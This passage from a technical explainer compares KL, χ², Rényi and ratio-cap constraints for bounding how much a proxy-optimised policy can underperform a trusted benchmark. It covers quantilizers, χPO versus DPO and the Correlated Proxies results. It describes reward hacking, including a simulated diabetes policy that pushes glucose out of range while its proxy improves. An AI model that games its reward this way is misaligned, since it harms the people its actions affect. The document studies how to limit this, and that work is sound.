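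A third reader likened the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are small changes to an image that make a classifier fail. The reader suggested comparing summaries of the responses as well as their tokens. The KL divergence between summaries is never larger than the KL divergence between the full texts, so a check on summaries adds protection only if it has a stricter limit or a better model of what normal summaries look like.

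### Bounded utility and a benchmark that is itself trusted

Several of these failures disappear if the true utility has a known range and performance is compared with that of the trusted policy. In the heavy-tailed example with a K of 0.02 nats, the proxy's mean rises by 2,000, but the square-root bound limits any fall in expected true utility to 10 per cent of its range.

Without an imitator, there is also no imitation error. A policy with finite K can't take any action that the trusted policy would never take. Limiting total variation distance instead of KL doesn't give this protection. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the best policy increases the probability only of actions that maximise the expected reward, even if the trusted policy is perfectly trustworthy. With a limit of 0.1, up to 10 per cent of the time it could take an action that the trusted policy would never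 take.

Clipping the reward doesn't bound the utility. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. If its reward is capped in both directions, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward, even though the ruinous one is worse for the agent's owner. Whether the harm has a limit depends on what the policy can affect.

The second condition is easier to meet when the trusted policy is a program. If people trust an earlier version of a model because of its record in use, they can use that version as the benchmark and compute its action probabilities exactly. They don't have to trust the humans whose text it learned from.

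Rare disasters remain possible even then, because a good record only shows that they are rare. If 300 independent runs pass without a disaster, the probability of one is below 1 per cent per run, with 95 per cent confidence. A new policy with a K of 0.082 nats per run could still cause one in up to 7.2 per cent of runs. After 3 million clean runs, this upper limit falls to 1 per cent for the same K. Testing 10,000 times as much therefore lowers the limit about sevenfold. Also reducing K to a tenth lowers it by about the same factor again, to 0.13 per cent.

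## Bounds from other divergences

Limiting KL divergence gives weak protection against rare disasters because the divergence needed to cause one grows only logarithmically with its rarity. Some other divergences give more weight to large probability ratios, so they limit rare events more tightly and require less knowledge of the benchmark's tails, but they usually grow much faster with the length of a run.

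### The χ² bound

Let w(τ) = P(τ | π)/P(τ | ρ) be the ratio of the probabilities that the two policies give to a trajectory. Its mean under the benchmark is 1, and its variance under the benchmark is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ² = E_ρ[(w − 1)²] = E_π[w] − 1.

Weighting the benchmark's runs by w turns an average under ρ into an average under π. Since the shortfall L has mean zero under ρ, the regret gap equals E_ρ[(w − 1)L]. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

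J(ρ) − J(π) ≤ √(Var_ρ(G) × χ²),

where Var_ρ(G) is the variance of the benchmark's return. The same number limits how much π can gain.

The two sides are equal when w − 1 is proportional to L. The worst policy for a given χ² therefore tilts the benchmark linearly, whereas the worst policy for a given K tilts it exponentially. A benchmark with only two trajectories always meets the condition for equality, up to sign. For the benchmark that flips one coin and repeats its choice for 100 rounds, χ² is 0.04 and the variance is 2,500, so the bound equals the true gap of 10.

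The inequality requires only a finite variance. For the earlier reward that exceeds t with probability exp(−√t), a KL budget does not limit the gain. The variance of that reward is 20, however, so a policy with a χ² divergence of 1 can raise the mean by at most 4.5. For the heavier tail 1/t², the variance is infinite, so the χ² bound does not limit the gain either.

To apply the bound to a disaster, let the return be 1 if the disaster happens and 0 otherwise. If the disaster has probability p under the benchmark, the return has variance p(1 − p), so π can raise the probability by at most √(p(1 − p)χ²). For p of one in a million and a χ² of 1, this limit is about 0.001. Because K never exceeds ln(1 + χ²), a χ² of 1 also implies that K is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A K of 0.69 on its own would allow a disaster probability as high as 0.068. If the disaster were a million times rarer under the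 benchmark, the χ² limit would fall a thousandfold, but the KL limit would fall only to 0.030.

### Growth over long runs

When both policies choose independently in each round, 1 + χ² for the whole run is the product of its values for the single rounds. In the running example, the value for one round is

0.2²/0.1 + 0.8²/0.9 = 10/9.

Over 100 rounds the product is about 37,600. With the benchmark's variance of 9, the bound is √(9 × 37,600) = 582. No policy can have a regret gap above 90 against this benchmark. The table compares this bound with the KL bound for independent rounds.

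| Rounds | Regret gap | χ² bound | KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 3 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| 60 | 6 | 55 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 582 | 14.9 |

The χ² bound is tighter than the KL bound when the total divergence is small. If the learned policy picks the bad arm with probability 0.11 instead of 0.2, the χ² divergence over 100 rounds is 0.117. The true gap is then 1, the χ² bound is 1.03, and the KL bound is 1.64.

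Someone who knows only χ² can still avoid the worst of this growth by bounding K with the inequality K ≤ ln(1 + χ²). In the 100-round example, ln(1 + χ²) is 10.5, which gives a bound of 23 on the performance gap.

The same crossover occurs in best-of-n sampling, without a long run. Mroueh proves that the χ² divergence of the best-of-n policy from the reference policy is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). For a normally distributed reward and n = 2, the χ² bound on the gain is 0.58 standard deviations, slightly below the KL bound of 0.62. For n = 1,000, the χ² bound is 22.3 standard deviations, while the KL bound is 3.44 and the actual gain is 3.24.

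KL divergence also has practical advantages. Zhao and colleagues point out that it is the only divergence that is both an f-divergence and a Bregman divergence. Being an f-divergence makes it easy to estimate from samples, because it is an average of a function of the probability ratio. It also suits common optimisation algorithms because it is a Bregman divergence.

### Rényi divergence and the tails of both policies

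The Rényi divergence connects KL and χ² through a parameter α, called its order. For positive α other than 1,

D_α(π‖ρ) = log E_ρ[w^α] / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence D_α approaches K as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α goes to infinity. For a given pair of policies, it never decreases as α rises. In the running example, it is 2.0 at α = ½, 4.4 at α = 1, 10.5 at α = 2 and 69.3 at α = ∞. When rounds are independent, their Rényi divergences add for every α. Their values of 1 + χ² multiply, because 1 + χ² is the exponential of D₂.

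For the same numerical limit, Rényi divergences of higher order bound the probability of rare events more tightly. Suppose the limit is ln 2 and the event has probability one in a million under the benchmark. The highest probability a policy can give it is 6.8 per cent at order 1, 0.56 per cent at order 1.5, 0.10 per cent at order 2 and 0.014 per cent at order 3.

Mroueh's tail-adaptive inequality uses orders between 0 and 1. It follows from a version of the Donsker–Varadhan formula that contains a log moment-generating function for each policy. If the return is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ_ρ² under the benchmark and σ_π² under the learned policy, then

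J(ρ) − J(π) ≤ √( 2[(1 − α)σ_π² + ασ_ρ²] D_α(π‖ρ)/α ).

As α approaches 1, this becomes the usual bound with K and the benchmark's variance proxy. As α approaches 0, it becomes the bound with KL(ρ‖π) and the learned policy's variance proxy. In the running example, with both variance proxies equal to 25, order ½ gives 14.2. This lies between the two KL bounds of 14.9 and 13.5, so it doesn't improve on the smaller one.

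The inequality is useful when each policy does something that the other never does. Suppose the benchmark takes action X in 1 per cent of runs, the learned policy takes action Y in those runs instead, and they otherwise behave identically. KL divergence is infinite in both directions, but D_½ is only 0.020. If returns lie in a known range, the inequality bounds the performance gap at 14 per cent of that range. Total variation distance gives a tighter bound of 1 per cent, but it gives no bound when returns are unbounded.

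For α below 1, the right-hand side of the inequality equals √(2[σ_ρ² + σ_π²(1 − α)/α]D_α), which is never below √(2σ_ρ²D_α). The ceiling on reward under a limit on D_α is therefore at least as high as under the same limit on K. The inequality doesn't support Mroueh's suggestion that training under the D_α limit may impose a lower ceiling. Mroueh cites experiments in which related penalties gave smaller gains than KL, and these results need another explanation.

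### Capping the probability ratio

The strictest option is to require w ≤ t for every trajectory. No outcome can then become more than t times as likely as it was under the benchmark. For any cost that is never negative,

E_π[cost] ≤ t × E_ρ[cost].

The bound requires only the benchmark's average cost, so it works even if that cost has infinite variance.

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent based on this idea. It ranks the benchmark's possible actions by a proxy for what people want, then samples from the top fraction q of the benchmark's probability. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, and all others get probability zero. The quantilizer's K is ln(1/q) and its χ² is 1/q − 1.

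If no action's probability can exceed t times its benchmark value, a policy maximizes its expected proxy score by filling the highest-ranked actions up to that cap until the probabilities sum to one. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains that varying the cap therefore gives the best available trade-offs between proxy utility and guaranteed protection against unmeasured harm. Pure imitation is the case q = 1.

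For example, with q = 1/16 and a normally distributed proxy, the quantilizer gains 1.97 standard deviations, and the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster rises to at most 16 in a million. Its KL divergence K is 2.77 nats. A policy limited only by a KL budget of 2.77 nats could gain 2.35 standard deviations, but it could also cause the disaster 24 per cent of the time. Best-of-16 sampling also multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 16, and it gains 1.77 standard deviations.

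A quantilizer has to rank whole plans, because the caps multiply if it chooses one step at a time. With q = ½ at each of 100 steps, some trajectories could become 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely. The protection also depends on how safe the benchmark is. If the benchmark causes harm in 5 per cent of runs, a cap of 16 allows harm in up to 80 per cent.

### A χ² penalty for preference data

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty, β log(π/ρ) equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt. DPO therefore fits the policy so that the difference in β log(π/ρ) between two responses best predicts which one people preferred.

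*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak to stop DPO from exploiting errors in what it has learned. The paper's method, χPO, replaces log w with w + log w, where w is now the probability ratio of a single response. This corresponds to a penalty of β(χ²/2 + K). χPO keeps the KL term because a χ² penalty alone can set probabilities to zero, which would break the formula that links the policy to the reward.

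The argument for χ² uses the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as before. Training on the reference policy's responses can keep the mean squared error of the learned reward, ε², small on those responses. The average absolute error on the new policy's responses is then at most √((1 + χ²)ε²). A comparable bound with KL would require knowing how heavy the error's tails are, which the mean squared error doesn't show.

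The penalty also caps the probability ratio w. Some response must have a ratio of 1 or less, since the probabilities sum to one. If rewards lie between 0 and R, w + log w is at most R/β higher at any other response than at that one, so no ratio exceeds 1 + R/β. Under a KL penalty, the same argument gives a cap of exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the caps are 11 and about 22,000.

For N comparisons and M candidate policies, the main theorem compares χPO's policy with any other policy π°. With probability at least 1 − δ and a suitable β, π° is better by at most a constant times

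V e^{2R} √( (1 + χ²(π°‖ρ)) log(M/δ)/N ),

where V limits the differences in reward that the candidate policies imply. So χPO competes with every policy that the reference policy's data cover well. Guarantees for DPO require the data to cover all the candidates. The theorem assumes that the optimal policy under the mixed penalty is among the candidates, and the best β depends on a divergence that nobody knows in advance. The factor e^{2R}, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the standard model of human preferences, is about 22,000 for R = 5.

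The paper illustrates the difference with an example in which a safe response has reward ½ and reference probability ½. Responses A and B each have reference probability 1/(2N), and the remaining response has reward 0. The learner knows that one of A and B has reward 1 and the other 0. In about one dataset in seven, neither A nor B appears, and the learner may wrongly guess that B has reward 1.

With N = 10,000 and β = 0.01, DPO's policy then gives B almost every time and earns 0.5 less than always giving the safe response. χPO's policy gives B 0.24 per cent of the time and earns about 0.001 less. Raising β to 0.11 reduces DPO's shortfall to 0.01 in this simple case, but Huang and colleagues use a more complicated construction to show that in general no choice of β is enough.

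Huang and colleagues compare χPO with DPO on one summarisation task, so the case for χPO is mainly theoretical. Zhao and colleagues' results also weaken the claim that KL itself is the problem. Their method combines the KL penalty with cautious reward estimates, and it only needs the data to cover the optimal policy. However, they measure success by the penalised objective, while Huang and colleagues measure it by expected reward alone.

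*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same rate in ε with a penalty on KL(ρ‖π). A penalty that needs little data can still control rare events poorly. If a disaster happens in one in a million runs under the benchmark and in 10 per cent of runs under a policy that otherwise copies it, KL(ρ‖π) is only 0.105 nats.

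### Correlated proxies and state–action frequencies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation c over the states and actions that a benchmark policy produces, because designers choose a proxy that tracks the true reward in ordinary behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the benchmark.

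They measure divergence between state–action frequencies, also called occupancy measures, instead of between trajectories. A policy's state–action frequency is the share of time it spends taking a given action in a given state, usually with a discount for later steps. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the average reward per step is an average over these frequencies. The theorem is

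true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − c²)χ²)] / c,

where χ² is the divergence between the two policies' frequencies. Each gain is per step, in standard deviations of that reward under the benchmark.

To prove the theorem, we standardise both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the benchmark, then subtract c times the true reward from the proxy. The difference has variance 1 − c² under the benchmark, so by Cauchy–Schwarz its mean under π is at most √((1 − c²)χ²). That mean equals the proxy gain minus c times the true gain, and rearranging gives the result.

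The right-hand side is zero for the benchmark, so a policy that maximises the right-hand side earns at least as much true reward as the benchmark, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement. For c = 0.8, the largest true gain it can guarantee is 0.5√χ². Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for every correlation between 0 and 1 there are problems in which some policy improves both rewards but the right-hand side never exceeds zero. Choosing the penalty weight requires an estimate of c, which requires some measurements of the true reward.

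Computing χ² from state–action frequencies instead of trajectories avoids the multiplication over rounds. In the running example, the frequencies are the probabilities of the two arms, so χ² is 0.111 however many rounds there are. The benchmark's reward has a variance of 0.09 per round, so the χ² bound is √(0.09 × 0.111) = 0.1 per round. Over 100 rounds the bound is 10, which equals the true gap, while the bound from trajectories is 582. The calculation also doesn't assume that rounds are independent.

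When the divergence compares frequencies of states and actions instead of whole trajectories, the environment's probabilities no longer cancel, so developers can't compute it from action probabilities alone. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the two policies' states and actions, then estimate the probability ratios from its output. Errors in this network weaken the guarantee. The frequencies also don't show how events are spread over runs, so a harmful action that takes up 0.1 per cent of steps could occur in up to 10 per cent of 100-step runs. And if the state has to include the whole history, its frequencies contain nearly as much information as trajectories, and the divergence can again grow exponentially.

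A penalty on action probabilities can stay small even when outcomes change a lot. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the benchmark at each step because the proxy rewarded lower insulin costs. Its action probabilities stayed close to the benchmark's, but patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a general guarantee like theirs. The square-root bound does limit the loss using action probabilities, but it also requires the length of the run and the range of the return, which their theorem doesn't.

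The penalties were tested on five tasks with PPO. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method.

| Task | Benchmark | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, state–action frequencies | χ², state–action frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
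| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

On glucose control, nearly all the improvement comes from penalising frequencies instead of actions, and the choice between KL and χ² matters little. In the gridworld, most of it comes from using χ² instead of KL. The best result on the pandemic task, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the frequencies of states alone. For the language model, each response counts as a single action, so both KL columns describe the same penalty. χ² does better than KL there by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs.

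These comparisons are somewhat optimistic because choosing the best weight requires the true reward. However, χ² and frequency-based penalties also worked over a wider range of weights. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a proxy but uses robust optimisation to prevent reward hacking.

### Comparison

The table compares the measures at similar strength, with a KL or Rényi divergence of ln 2, a χ² of 1, or a ratio cap of 2. The growth column assumes that the policies choose independently in each round and differ by the same amount every time. The last column gives the highest probability that a policy within the limit can assign to an event that has probability one in a million under the benchmark.

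| Measure | What must be known about the reward | Growth of the bound with n | Rare event |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | A limit on the benchmark's log moment-generating function | Linear | 6.8% of runs |
| χ² between trajectories | The variance of the benchmark's return | Exponential | 0.1% of runs |
| Rényi, order ½ | Variance proxies under both policies | Linear | 50% of runs |
| Cap on the trajectory ratio | The benchmark's mean cost, if costs are never negative | Exponential | 0.0002% of runs |
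| χ² between state–action frequencies | The variance of the benchmark's reward per step | Linear | 0.1% of steps |
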